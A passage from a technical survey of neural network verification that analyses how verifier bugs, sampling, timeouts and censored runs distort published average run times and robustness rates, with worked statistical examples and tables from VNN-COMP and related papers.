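The encoded formulas are useful for testing because Manino and colleagues can choose the correct verdict in advance. To build a formula that has a solution, they choose an assignment and add only clauses that it satisfies. To build one without a solution, they start from the contradiction "x1 and not x1" and repeatedly replace a clause C with two clauses, "C or x2" and "C or not x2", using a new variable each time. The two new clauses can both be true only if C is true, so the formula still has no solution however long it grows. On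 the networks that encode these formulas, PeSCo returned ten verdicts, all of which were incorrect "holds" verdicts.

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on classifiers trained to contain counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues pick a random point in the box around an input and train the network to mislabel that point while labelling attacked inputs correctly. They keep the planted error small, since a large one is easier for an attack to find, and discard any instance where a stronger attack succeeds. A verifier's own attack is then unlikely to find the counterexample, so the verifier has to start its search, and if it returns "holds", it has a bug. The 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples, which exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The benchmark also includes instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property fails, but Kaulen and colleagues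 report that every property does fail in the version used at VNN-COMP 2025.

A tool that passes these tests may still have bugs they don't trigger, and a later version may introduce new ones. The 2024 version of ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the 2025 version gave ten, and the 2026 version gave none.

### Wrong verdicts and average times

A wrong verdict distorts the average run time most when it replaces a slow run. Suppose a verifier needs 30 seconds for each of eight regions and 500 seconds for each of two others, for an average of 124 seconds. If a bug makes it return "holds" after two seconds on the two slow regions, the average falls to 24.4 seconds. Someone who saw only the timings would think the tool was faster. The bug that Troxell and colleagues found was in a step before the main search, so its wrong verdicts probably came early too.

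Counts of settled instances can be misleading in the same way. The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC gave sharply more "holds" verdicts on the C programs, but many of them were wrong because of a faulty proof method. After its developers focused on correctness on such programs, wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero.

Wrong verdicts caused by rounding probably affect the average run time less. They occur only when the margin is very small, which usually means the radius is close to the threshold, where runs are slow anyway. Jia and Rinard found that their solver often became extremely slow as they approached the threshold. A false "violated" verdict can still end a long search early.

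Removing runs with wrong verdicts could make the average run time too low, because their regions may be among the slowest. Those regions have to be timed again with a corrected tool.

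## What does an average over sampled regions tell us?

An average run time over sampled regions estimates how long one more region will take, if the new region comes from the same source as the sample. It can help set a time budget and, with the right sampling, estimate the total time for a large region cut into boxes. It is a poor guide to how long the slowest region will take, to run times on other networks, and to whether a network is safe.

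We assume for now that either every run finishes, or we measure time only up to a cutoff c and count a run that reaches it as exactly c seconds.

### What the average estimates

Let T(R) be the run time on region R, and let D be the probability distribution from which the user draws regions. For example, D might give each of the 10,000 images in a test set an equal chance and put a box of radius ε around the chosen one. The sample average then estimates the expected value

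μ = E[min(T(R), c)], with R drawn from D

This number belongs to one distribution, network, property, radius, verifier and machine. Changing any of them can change μ.

The definition also has to account for randomness in the verifier. Even a solver that makes no random choices can take very different times on two equivalent versions of a problem. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) reports an example with SCIP, a solver for mixed-integer programs. Listing one test problem's constraints in five different random orders had a large effect on the run time, although the problem was unchanged. Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a small network with five random seeds, and every instance had the same outcome each time, though the run times could still have varied.

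A user can fix the seed, in which case μ describes that seed only, or draw a new seed for every run and average over seeds as well. Repeating runs on the same region adds little. With n regions and k runs on each, the variance of the average is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

where σ_b² is the variance between regions and σ_w² the variance between seeds on one region. A user with time for 1,000 runs could use 1,000 regions once each or 200 regions five times each. The second term is the same for both plans, but the first is five times as large with 200 regions.

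Published averages often come without a stated distribution over regions. In the VNN-COMP rules, Ladner and colleagues define a benchmark as a set of related instances, which may differ in radius and cutoff. The proposer of a benchmark chooses its instances, and their cutoffs may total at most six hours. Unless the proposer drew the instances at random, their average run time describes only those instances.

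### Sampling error

If the n regions are independent draws from D and every time lies between 0 and c, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the error of the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average differs from μ by less than

c · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With a cutoff of 1,000 seconds, 100 regions give a half-width of about 136 seconds and 10,000 regions give 13.6 seconds. The half-width shrinks with the square root of n, so a half-width of one second would take about 1.8 million regions. It is also proportional to the cutoff. One example in the VNN-COMP rules is a benchmark of 100 instances with 3.6 minutes each. For a random sample of that kind, the half-width would be 29 seconds.

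The interval is wide because it holds for every possible distribution of times between 0 and c. The more familiar interval, the average plus or minus about two standard errors, is usually much narrower, but it uses the sample to estimate how much the times vary. Suppose that 1% of regions reach the cutoff of 1,000 seconds and the others take one second, so μ is about 11 seconds. A sample of 100 regions contains no slow region with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. In that case every sampled time is one second, the standard error is zero, and the familiar interval contains only the value of one second. Hoeffding's interval extends up to 137 seconds, so it includes μ.

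The empirical Bernstein inequality is a compromise. It uses the sample variance V but adds a term for slow regions that the sample may have missed:

√(2V · ln(4/δ) / n) + 7c · ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1))

In the same example, a typical sample of 10,000 regions has a variance of about 9,900, and the half-width is about 4 seconds instead of 13.6. With 100 regions, the second term alone is 103 seconds, so the true average could still be much higher than the sample average even if all 100 times are identical.

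None of these intervals is valid for uncapped run times unless the user knows an upper limit on those times. Without a limit, a region too rare to appear in any practical sample could take long enough to raise μ by any amount.

### Overlapping regions and related runs

The formulas require independent draws, but the regions may overlap. If a user draws two images independently and the boxes around them share some or even all of their inputs, the two run times are still independent observations from D.

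Dependence comes from how the user selects the regions. Neighbouring frames of a video, or ten boxes placed around the same image, probably have similar run times. Suppose a user draws 100 images and verifies ten boxes around each. The safe method is to average the ten times for each image and treat the result as one observation. Then n is 100, and Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of 136 seconds for a 1,000-second cutoff. Using n = 1,000 would give 43 seconds, which is too small. If the ten times differ, averaging them makes each image's result less variable, but Hoeffding's formula does not account for that.

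The same caution applies to König and colleagues' comparison of verifiers, which used 100 images per network at nine radii each, or 900 runs per network. The nine boxes around each image are nested, so the sample contains only 100 independent draws.

The time for a region can also depend on which regions came before it, if the verifier carries over conflicts from one run to the next. The average then describes the regions in that order, and the same regions in another order could take more or less time.

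### A budget for more regions

Using the average to plan further runs is valid if the new regions come from the same distribution and everything else stays fixed. The expected time for m more regions is m · μ. The actual total will differ from this, because the new regions are a random sample too. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over the m new regions differs from the average over the n old ones by less than

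c · √(ln(2/δ) / 2 · (1/n + 1/m))

If 10,000 old regions took an average of 60 seconds each, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds, the best estimate of the total for 1,000 new regions is 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours. The half-width is 45 seconds per region, so a cautious user would allow for 4 to 29 hours. Most of this uncertainty comes from the new sample, so timing more old regions would hardly reduce it.

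The budget covers run time but does not guarantee verdicts, because a run stopped at the cutoff uses its full share without determining whether the property holds.

Time budgets matter most when one task needs many verifier runs. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that checking a network that controls a physical system may require calling the verifier many times. The system's earlier states help determine which region the verifier checks next, so a sample of unrelated regions could give the wrong average. The sample should come from complete runs of the system.

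### The total time over a partition

Suppose a user cuts a large input region into K boxes and wants to know how long verifying all of them would take. If every box has the same chance of being in the sample, the total is K times the expected time per box. With 100,000 boxes at an average of one second each, the estimate is 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours on one machine.

The error grows by the same factor K. If the one-second average comes from 10,000 sampled boxes with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds, Hoeffding's upper limit is 14.6 seconds per box, or 17 days in total. If the sampled times hardly vary, the empirical Bernstein limit is about two seconds per box, or 56 hours in total. After taking this sample, the user has already verified a tenth of the boxes, so it may be simpler to verify the rest.

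When boxes differ in size, sampling random points and verifying the box around each one selects larger boxes more often. Suppose one box fills half the region and takes 100 seconds to verify, while 50 small boxes fill 1% each and take one second each. Verifying all 51 boxes takes 150 seconds. But a random point lands in the large box half the time, so the average over sampled points is 50.5 seconds, and multiplying by 51 gives an estimate of about 2,576 seconds. The user can correct this by dividing each time by the probability of drawing its box. The large box then contributes 100/0.5 = 200 seconds and a small one 1/0.01 = 100 seconds. Half the draws are still the large box, so the average is 150 seconds, the true total.

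Boxes around data points don't allow such a correction, because they usually leave most of the region uncovered and lie where the data are. The network g(x) = 1 − max(|x1|, |x2|) from the earlier sections shows the difference. The square where both coordinates lie between −0.9 and 0.9 divides into 81 boxes of radius 0.1. In the four corner boxes the relaxed bound is exactly zero, so each proof takes three nodes. The other 77 boxes take one node each, for a total of 89.

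A uniform sample of these boxes estimates the right average, 89/81, or about 1.1 nodes. If the data points cluster at (0.8, 0.8), boxes of the same radius around them take three nodes each, so the estimated total is 243. If the data points cluster at the origin, the estimate is 81, and the sample includes none of the boxes that need a search. The error is modest here because a search never needs more than seven nodes, but a network with thousands of ReLUs has no comparable limit in practice.

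### The slowest region

You can't tell from an average how long the slowest region takes. Suppose that 1% of regions take 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, and the rest take one second. The expected time is about 1,001 seconds. A sample of 100 regions has a 0.37 probability of including no slow ones. In that case the average is one second, about a thousandth of the expected time. With one slow region the sample average is about 1,001 seconds, and with two it is about 2,001.

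In some experiments, about 1% of queries are slow. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find small parts of image networks that provably behave like the whole network, and limits each query to 45 seconds of branch and bound. In its main experiments, 1% of queries timed out for both handwritten digits and small colour photographs, 1.6% for traffic signs, and 5% for TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on taxiways.

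A sample with no slow regions still puts an upper limit on how common they are. If a share p of all regions is slow, the probability of missing them in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the share of slow regions is at most about 3/n. For 100 sampled regions the limit is about 3%, and for 10,000 it is about 0.03%. If the sample contains one slow region, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The user has to decide what counts as slow before looking at the times, because setting the threshold just above the largest observed time would guarantee a count of zero.

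Even a small share of slow boxes can account for most of the total run time. If 10,000 boxes sampled from a partition of 100,000 all run fast, about 30 slow ones could still remain. At 100,000 seconds each, they would add 35 days to the estimated 28 hours.

The true expected time also limits the share of slow regions. By Markov's inequality, at most 1/k of the regions can take k times the expected time or longer. Soltanalian uses this in his hardness proof to turn a verifier with a bounded expected time into one with a fixed cutoff. If the verifier stops any run that reaches 100 times the bound, it stops at most 1% of runs. In the example above, 100 times the expected time is about 100,100 seconds, and almost exactly 1% of the regions take nearly that long, so the inequality can't be tightened much.

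However, the inequality uses the true expected time, and a sample average can be far below that if the sample missed the slow regions. The inequality also doesn't limit the maximum time. If one region in a billion took a billion seconds (about 32 years), it would add only one second to the expected time.

### Medians and quantiles

The median is the time within which half the regions finish. In the example with 1% slow regions, it is one second, and almost every sample of 100 regions will give that answer. For a user who wants to know how long a typical run takes, the median is more useful than the average, which doesn't match any region's run time.

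A user can put an interval around the median run time without a cutoff or assumptions about the distribution's shape. With 100 independent regions sorted by run time, the true median lies between the 40th and 61st run times with a probability of at least 96%. This is because each run time has an even chance of falling below the median, like a coin landing heads, and 100 tosses rarely give fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads.

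Higher quantiles require larger samples. To be 95% sure that the longest observed time is at least the 95th percentile, a user needs to sample 59 regions, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. The 99th percentile requires 299 regions.

The median, however, does not help us estimate total run time. In the example, multiplying it by 100,000 boxes gives 28 hours, but the expected total is more than three years.

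Two sets of regions can also have similar averages even though their run times are distributed differently. α,β-CROWN settled about 180 of the 500 photographs tested by Kaulen and colleagues within ten seconds and at most 15 more in the remaining ten minutes. For the C programs that Manino and colleagues tested, correct verdicts were spread more evenly over the 900 seconds. A longer cutoff would probably bring few new verdicts for the photographs and more for the C programs. A plot of how many regions finish within each time shows this difference and requires no extra runs.

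An average speed-up factor can also mislead readers about the total run time. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) presents Oliva, a verifier that changes the order in which branch and bound explores its subproblems. Compared with an ordinary search, one version of Oliva was 7.27 times as fast on average, with a median of 2.21 and a range from 0.02 to 80.97, where a factor below 1 means that Oliva was slower. The average does not show that the total time fell to a seventh. For example, if one region drops from 80 seconds to 1 and another rises from 1,000 to 2,000, the average factor is about 40, yet the total time almost doubles.

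### Other radii, networks and verifiers

Using an average from one setting to estimate run time in another requires a tested model of how the settings are related. Reusing the average unchanged can be far off, as the measurements in earlier sections show. On one of Liu and colleagues' digit networks, the average rose from 3.6 to 81 seconds when the radius tripled. Tjeng and colleagues measured 3.5 and 136 seconds on two networks with the same architecture.

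Comparisons between verifiers don't carry over safely either. König and colleagues ran three GPU verifiers on many published ReLU networks with a radius of 0.012 and a cutoff of one hour. The averages cover the instances that at least one of the three tools settled:

| Verifier | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 96 s | 814 s |
| MN-BaB | 325 s | 1,110 s |
| BaDNB | 1,760 s | 116 s |

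BaDNB was the slowest tool on digits and the fastest on photographs. Its slow result on digits was mainly due to errors rather than slow searching. BaDNB left 1,312 of the 2,500 digit instances unsettled, and every one of them ended in an error, often because the software did not support the network's structure. König and colleagues counted each unsettled instance as 3,600 seconds. The digit instances that BaDNB did settle took about 25 seconds on average. The figure of 1,760 seconds is therefore misleading for a user whose network loads without trouble.

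An average over several radii can't replace an average at the radius of interest, because it may be higher or lower. When König and colleagues pooled nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, VeriNet's average run time on digits rose from 263 to 367 seconds, while BaDNB's on photographs fell from 116 to 100 seconds.

The timeout rate can also change with the property being verified. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the property includes a tolerance for how far the outputs may differ. In experiments with varied tolerances, the timeout rate averaged 3.6% for digits and 8.6% for TaxiNet, compared with 1% and 5% in the main experiments.

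Some models predict run times for new instances. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, studied five solvers for logic and planning problems. They ran each solver with 100 random seeds on thousands of instances, and trained a small neural network to predict the whole distribution of run times from an instance's features. On instances left out of the training, its predictions for four of the seven data sets came close to the best fit obtainable by running the solver on those instances.

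That is the right kind of test, but the new instances came from the same family as the old ones. Eggensperger and colleagues state that their method assumes large, homogeneous sets of instances in which every run finishes. To support predictions for a new ReLU network, a modeller would have to leave whole networks out of the training data, then compare the predicted and measured averages for those networks. Predictions for new radii or verifiers would need the same kind of test. The five numbers of the Difficulty Profile in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* could be inputs to such a model. The model may not predict well, since Kaulen and colleagues' predictions of run time were sometimes worse than guessing the average, even within a single network.

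### Run times and safety

The average run time doesn't show whether a network is safe, because violations are often quick to find and the slowest runs are often proofs of safety with a small margin.

The verdicts are more informative than the run times, but they cover only the sampled regions. If the property holds on all 100 sampled boxes, then with 95% confidence, at most about 3% of boxes drawn the same way violate it. This is the 3/n limit again, applied to violations instead of slow runs. It can be useful for judging how often a classifier is robust on images like those in the test set.

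An average over sampled boxes does not prove that the property holds for the whole region. If a user cuts a region into 100,000 boxes and the verifier returns "holds" for 10,000 sampled ones, about 30 of the others could still contain a counterexample, and one is enough to violate the property. Sampling boxes has the same weakness as sampling inputs, although each box covers infinitely many inputs. The guarantee that makes complete verification worthwhile applies only once the verifier has reached a verdict on every box.

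### Low averages and worst-case hardness

Verification is NP-hard, yet many published average run times are a few seconds. This is possible because NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, which may be rare or missing in the distribution a user samples from.

The average run time can be low even when some regions take exponential time. For example, in a family of problems of size N, one region in 2^N could take 2^N seconds and the others one second. The expected time would be below two seconds for every N, although at N = 50 the slowest region would take about 36 million years.

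Hardness does not predict a high average run time either. Soltanalian's theorem does involve an expected time, but it averages over random changes to the weights. A user who samples regions keeps the weights fixed and averages over the regions, and the theorem does not establish what that average is for any particular network.

### When is a distribution heavy-tailed?

People sometimes call run times heavy-tailed when a few runs take very long. The term has a more exact meaning, in which the share of runs longer than t falls only as a power of t:

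P(T > t) ≈ C · t^(−a)

If a is 1 or less, the expected time is infinite, and the sample average keeps drifting upwards as the sample grows. If a is between 1 and 2, the expected time is finite but the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error is meaningless. (Some authors use a wider definition that includes the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Its expected time and variance are both finite.)

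The run times in the example with 1% slow regions are not heavy-tailed, because no run takes longer than 100,000 seconds. Rare slow regions alone are therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail.

Branch and bound could produce run times with a power-law tail. Suppose the search tree reaches depth d or more with probability q^d, and the run time doubles with each level. Then the share of runs longer than t falls as t^(−a), with a = log2(1/q). If half of all searches that reach a given depth go one level deeper, q is 1/2 and a is 1.

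On a fixed network, such a tail is bounded, because the depth can't exceed the number of unstable ReLUs. If q = 1/2, a search of depth zero takes one unit of time, and there are at most 50 ReLUs to split, then the expected time is 26 units. But searches at least 20 levels deep contribute 16 of those units, and only about one in 10,000 samples of 100 regions would contain such a search. In practice, a sample average would be as unreliable as if the expected time were infinite.

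To show that a verifier's run times have a heavy tail, a researcher would need run times that span several powers of ten, with few runs stopped at a cutoff. On logarithmic axes, the share of runs longer than t should then fall along a straight line. A log-normal distribution can also look nearly straight over a short range, so the researcher would have to show that a power law fits the longest times better. This takes a lot of data. If the tail exponent a is 1, only one in a hundred of the runs above some starting point lasts at least 100 times as long as that point, so 1,000 runs above it yield about ten. Separating proofs from violations would also help, because a mixture of two ordinary distributions can resemble a heavy tail.

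Nobody seems to have published such a test for neural network verifiers. The nearest evidence concerns other solvers or other quantities. Eggensperger and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Gomes and colleagues on heavy-tailed phenomena in satisfiability and constraint problems. In Eggensperger and colleagues' own data, the log-normal distribution fitted best in most cases. They checked each fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted shares of runs finished by any given time. The test rejected the log-normal for 0% to 15.2% of the instances, depending on the data set, and the exponential for 14% to 100%.

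These results do not rule out heavy tails. Eggensperger and colleagues kept only instances that the solver always finished within the cutoff, which removes the cases where a heavy tail would be most visible. With 100 runs per instance, only about one run lies beyond the 99th percentile, and the test is not very sensitive to such extremes. Their distributions also describe run times for different seeds on one instance, and run times over different regions could follow another pattern.

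*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* applies the same test to the threshold radii of sampled inputs instead of their run times. The results were consistent with a log-normal distribution for 11 of 12 digit networks, but not for most networks trained on attacked images. A similar study could record run times at a fixed radius, though the paper found that complete verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions for some networks on photographs and traffic signs. A time limit would cut off the slowest runs, which matter most for the tail.

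A user who only wants the expected run time up to a cutoff c does not need to know how the tail behaves beyond c. Times capped at c lie between 0 and c, so their variance is always finite and Hoeffding's interval holds.

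## What happens to the average when runs time out or are left out?

When a run reaches the cutoff, the user learns only that the verifier needs more time than the cutoff allows. Statisticians call such a time censored. The same problem arises in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive, and most of the methods for handling it come from such studies.

When all runs have the same cutoff, leaving out the runs that time out makes the average too low, because each would have taken longer than any run that finished. Recording them as the cutoff time also makes the average too low, but by less.

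A run can also end early without a verdict because the tool crashes, runs out of memory, cannot read the network, or gives up and returns "unknown". If a tool crashes after three seconds, it would probably crash again under a longer cutoff and leave the region unsettled, so three seconds is not a lower limit on the time needed for a verdict.

### Four averages of the same runs

Suppose two verifiers, A and B, run on the same 100 regions with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds per region. A settles 90 regions in 10 seconds each and times out on the other ten. B takes 12 seconds each on the same 90 regions and 500 seconds each on the other ten.

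| Average run time | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| over the regions that the tool settled | 10 s | 60.8 s |
| over the regions that both tools settled | 10 s | 12 s |
| over all regions, with a timeout as 1,000 s | 109 s | 60.8 s |
| over all regions, with a timeout as 2,000 s | 209 s | 60.8 s |

The solved-only average in the first row makes B look six times as slow as A because B solved ten hard regions that A did not. If B had crashed on those ten, its average would have fallen to 12 seconds. The second row compares the two tools fairly on 90 regions but leaves out the ten where they differ most.

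The third row estimates the expected time up to the cutoff, which the previous section called μ. It is the right figure for a time budget, but it depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 100 seconds, both tools time out on the ten hard regions, and A averages 19 seconds to B's 20.8. B has the lower average once the cutoff passes 518 seconds.

The fourth row is PAR2, the penalised average run time with a factor of two, which the SAT Competition for logic solvers uses for its rankings. It counts a timeout as twice the cutoff because a user who waits 1,000 seconds without getting a verdict is worse off than one who gets a verdict in that time. The choice of factor is a matter of judgment, and a factor of ten would raise A's average to 1,009 seconds. PAR2 can rank tools but does not estimate run time. Running A on 100 more such regions would take about 10,900 seconds, not the 20,900 that PAR2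 would imply.

Another common practice is to average over the regions that at least one tool settled, as König and colleagues did in their comparison of GPU verifiers. A tool's average then depends on which other tools were compared. If A is the only tool, its ten timeouts are excluded and it averages 10 seconds. If B is added and settles those ten regions, they count again and A's average rises to 109 seconds, although A's runs are the same.

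### Survival curves

A survival curve shows, for every time t, the share of runs that are still unfinished:

S(t) = P(T > t)

A's curve stays at 1 until 10 seconds, then drops to 0.1 and stays there until the cutoff. B's curve drops to 0.1 at 12 seconds and to 0 at 500 seconds. The area under each curve up to the cutoff is the expected run time if unfinished runs are counted as ending at the cutoff. This area is 10 + 0.1 · 990 = 109 seconds for A and 12 + 0.1 · 488 = 60.8 seconds for B.

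If all runs have the same cutoff, one can read S(t) directly from the data by counting. With different cutoffs, the usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each time when runs finish, it multiplies the current share by

1 − (runs that finish at this time) / (runs still under way just before it)

Suppose a user starts ten runs and four finish at 10 seconds. The user stops two others at 100 seconds. Of the remaining four, two finish at 300 seconds and two reach the cutoff of 1,000 seconds. The estimated share of unfinished runs falls to 0.6 at 10 seconds. At 300 seconds, two of the four runs still going finish, so it falls to 0.6 · (1 − 2/4) = 0.3. Counting the two stopped runs as unfinished would give 0.4, and leaving them out would give 0.25. The area under the estimated curve is 394 seconds, which estimates the average run time if every run had a cutoff of 1,000 seconds.

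The Kaplan–Meier method works only if the runs stopped early would have gone on like the ones that continued. If the user stopped two runs because their bounds had hardly improved, those runs would probably have taken longer than the others, and 0.3 would be too low. The early-stopping program of Kaulen and colleagues stops runs for this reason, so the method shouldn't treat its stops as ordinary cutoffs. It shouldn't treat crashes as ordinary cutoffs either, and the simplest way to include a crashed run is to count it as unfinished at every later time.

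Papers on verifiers more often show the same information in a cactus plot. For each tool, it ranks the settled regions from fastest to slowest and plots run time against rank. A's curve is flat at 10 seconds and ends at the 90th region. B's is flat at 12 seconds up to the 90th region, then jumps to 500 seconds and stays there up to the 100th.

A cactus plot sorts each tool's regions separately, so it doesn't show which regions each tool settled. Two tools that each settle 90 of 100 regions at the same speed have identical curves whether they fail on the same ten regions or on ten different ones. If they fail on different ones, running both tools would settle every region. A scatter plot with one point per region and one tool's time on each axis shows whether the failures overlap.

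### Run times beyond the cutoff

We cannot determine from the recorded times alone how long the unfinished runs would have taken. Two distributions of run times that agree up to the largest cutoff produce the same data, however much they differ beyond it. For example, A's ten unfinished regions might take 1,001 seconds each or a year each.

Some quantities are still certain. A's median is 10 seconds because more than half of its runs took 10 seconds, and its 95th percentile is above 1,000 seconds. If a share p of runs is unfinished at the cutoff c, raising the cutoff to C adds between 0 and p · (C − c) to the average. With a cutoff of 10,000 seconds, A's average would be between 109 and 1,009 seconds, but without a cutoff it has no upper limit.

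In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, verification of the wide image classifier timed out at 1,000 seconds on 14.33% of 10,000 images. Those timeouts alone add 143 seconds to the average. With a cutoff of 10,000 seconds, the same images would add between 143 and 1,433 seconds. Verification of the standard version timed out on 6.58% of images, which would add between 66 and 658 seconds with the longer cutoff. The two ranges overlap, so these images could add more to the average for the standard network than for the wide one.

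A researcher can estimate the average by assuming a shape for the distribution of run times, but the estimate then depends on that assumption. For an exponential distribution, the standard estimate is the total recorded time divided by the number of runs that finished. For A this is 10,900 / 90, or about 121 seconds. An exponential distribution with that average would leave only about one run in 4,000 unfinished after 1,000 seconds, but A left one in ten, so that distribution does not fit.

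Even a perfect fit to A's run times up to the 1,000-second cutoff would not determine A's average. If the share of runs still unfinished after t seconds falls as 0.1 · (1,000/t)^a beyond the cutoff, this tail adds 100/(a − 1) seconds to the average. The added time is 100 seconds for a = 2, 1,000 seconds for a = 1.1, and infinite for a = 1. A's recorded runs are consistent with all three values of a.

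Longer runs can narrow the range, and rerunning a random sample of the timeouts may be enough. For the wide classifier, rerunning all 1,433 timeouts with a cutoff of 10,000 seconds could take 166 days on one machine, while rerunning 100 chosen at random would take at most 12. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample would estimate what all 1,433 images add to the average to within about 175 seconds, with 95% confidence. That is much narrower than a range of 143 to 1,433 seconds, but times beyond 10,000 seconds would still be unmeasured.

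### What counts as a failure

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* reports average run times with and without timeouts for a small experiment. The experiment uses polynomial networks rather than ReLU networks, but the averages are calculated the same way. Troxell and colleagues raised the degree of the polynomials and ran α,β-CROWN on five instances at each degree, with a limit of 300 seconds.

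| Degree | Settled, of 5 | Average of the settled runs | Average with timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 8.00 s | 8.00 s |
| 18 | 4 | 8.53 s | 68.43 s |
| 20 | 3 | 9.50 s | 129.13 s |
| 22 | 2 | 8.85 s | 187.51 s |

The degree seems hardly to matter if one looks only at the third column. The last column rises steeply, mostly because each timeout adds about 60 seconds. A limit of 600 seconds would have roughly doubled that amount if the same runs had still timed out. The averages also imply that the timed-out runs lasted 307 to 309 seconds, so the limit probably didn't cover all of the tool's work.

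In their main comparison, Troxell and colleagues count a timeout as 600 seconds. These are the results for the 31 ReLU instances whose radius they set from the exact threshold. The last column shows how much timeouts alone would add to the average if every instance the tool failed to settle correctly had timed out.

| Tool | Correct, of 31 | Published average | Minimum if all failures were timeouts |
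|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 242.4 s | 232.3 s |
| Marabou | 19 | 228.9 s | 232.3 s |
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 126.9 s | 77.4 s |
| PyRAT | 19 | 98.9 s | 232.3 s |
| nnenum | 24 | 136.1 s | 135.5 s |

According to the appendix, the averages cover settled instances and timeouts but leave out errors, unsupported networks and "unknown" results. PyRAT has the lowest average, 98.9 seconds, although it settled no more instances than α,β-CROWN or Marabou. If all 12 of its failures had been timeouts, they alone would have contributed 232 seconds to the average. An average of 98.9 seconds means that at most three of them can have been timeouts.

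Across all 225 new instances, PyRAT ended 25 runs with a timeout or "unknown" and 40 with an error or an unsupported network. It timed out on all 22 polynomial instances, so all the other families together had only three timeouts or unknowns. At least nine of the 12 failures were therefore errors or unsupported networks. Errors seem more likely than unsupported networks, because PyRAT could read and settle 19 instances from the same family.

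If all 12 failures counted as 600 seconds, PyRAT's average would rise from less than half of α,β-CROWN's to slightly above it, at between 244 and 293 seconds. This comparison is more useful for a user who needs verdicts from this version of the tool. A developer comparing the speed of the search itself would do better to leave the errors out and compare times only on instances that both tools settled.

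The average can also contain no information about speed. PyRAT's published average for the 22 polynomial instances is exactly 360.0 seconds, the cutoff for those runs.

### Percentages that leave out timeouts

Leaving out timeouts can distort a percentage as well as an average time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses α,β-CROWN to test circuits, which are small parts of a network. A circuit is robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output throughout boxes around three chosen inputs. The paper first looks for circuits by checking only the inputs themselves, then uses the verifier to determine how many of these circuits are robust. The published robustness rates leave out the circuits whose check reached the 45-second limit.

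Leaving out the runs that timed out amounts to assuming that their circuits are robust as often as the rest. Without that assumption, if a share u of the checks timed out and the published rate among the rest is r, the rate for all circuits lies between (1 − u) · r and (1 − u) · r + u. The lower bound is the rate if none of the missing circuits are robust, and the upper bound is the rate if all of them are.

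| Network's task | Circuits | Timed out | Published rate | Possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 1 | 19.2% | 19% to 20% |
| Colour photographs | 100 | 1 | 46.5% | 46% to 47% |
| Traffic signs | 129 | 2 | 27.6% | 27.1% to 28.7% |
| Guiding aircraft on taxiways | 100 | 5 | 9.5% | 9% to 14% |

For the first three networks, the omission matters less than the sampling error, since the published standard errors are four or five percentage points. For the taxiway network, TaxiNet, the true rate could be almost 50% higher than the published one. Violations are often quick to find, so a check that times out is more likely than average to involve a robust circuit, and the true rates may lie nearer the upper end of the possible range.

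An average timeout rate can be far below the rate in one setting. In the paper's TaxiNet tests, an average of 8.6% of checks timed out across five tolerance settings. The published rates and standard errors imply that 19 of 100 checks timed out at the tightest tolerance and two at the loosest. At the tightest tolerance, the published robustness rate is 32.1%, but the rate over all 100 checks could be anywhere from 26% to 45%, depending on how the 19 that timed out would have ended.

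Timeouts were far more common in a second set of experiments. There, the neurons outside the circuit take any values that the full network could compute for inputs near a chosen one. The paper tests circuits that it found by replacing those neurons' outputs with zeros or with their average values. For colour photographs, it left out 31% of the cases, even though the final checks had up to 120 seconds. The published robustness rates are 46.4% for circuits found with zeros and 33.3% for those found with averages. With the missing cases, the first could be anything from 32% to 63% and the second from 23% to 54%, so the published figures do not establish which method is better. (The paper dropped a case if either method's check timed out, so its full records might narrow these ranges.)

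The paper's main conclusion is safer. It compares these circuits with ones that the verifier certified during the search, all of which are robust, and even 63% is far below 100%. The search removes a part of the network only after the verifier has certified the smaller circuit, so a timeout should leave the part in place. The resulting circuit may be larger than necessary, but it is still robust.

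### Times from the competition

The published run times from VNN-COMP are tempting material for averages, but the competition's rules make such averages hard to interpret.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the cutoff for each instance. Ladner and colleagues list 1,080 instances with a total budget of six hours for safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers, or an average of 20 seconds each. VGGNet16, a large image classifier, has the same total budget for 18 instances, or an average of 20 minutes each. If the two benchmarks are pooled and timeouts are counted at the cutoff, a timeout on VGGNet16 adds 60 times as much to the total, on average, as one on safeNLP. A Kaplan–Meier estimate can combine different cutoffs, but only if the cutoffs are unrelated to difficulty, and proposers may well give hard instances more time.

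The organisers also adjust the cutoffs for start-up time, using each tool's shortest run on a trivial network. Without this adjustment, ACT, which has an overhead of 10.9 seconds, would have lost more than half of a 20-second limit before it started work. The adjustment covers only the minimum overhead, so a tool that needs longer to load a large network gets no extra time.

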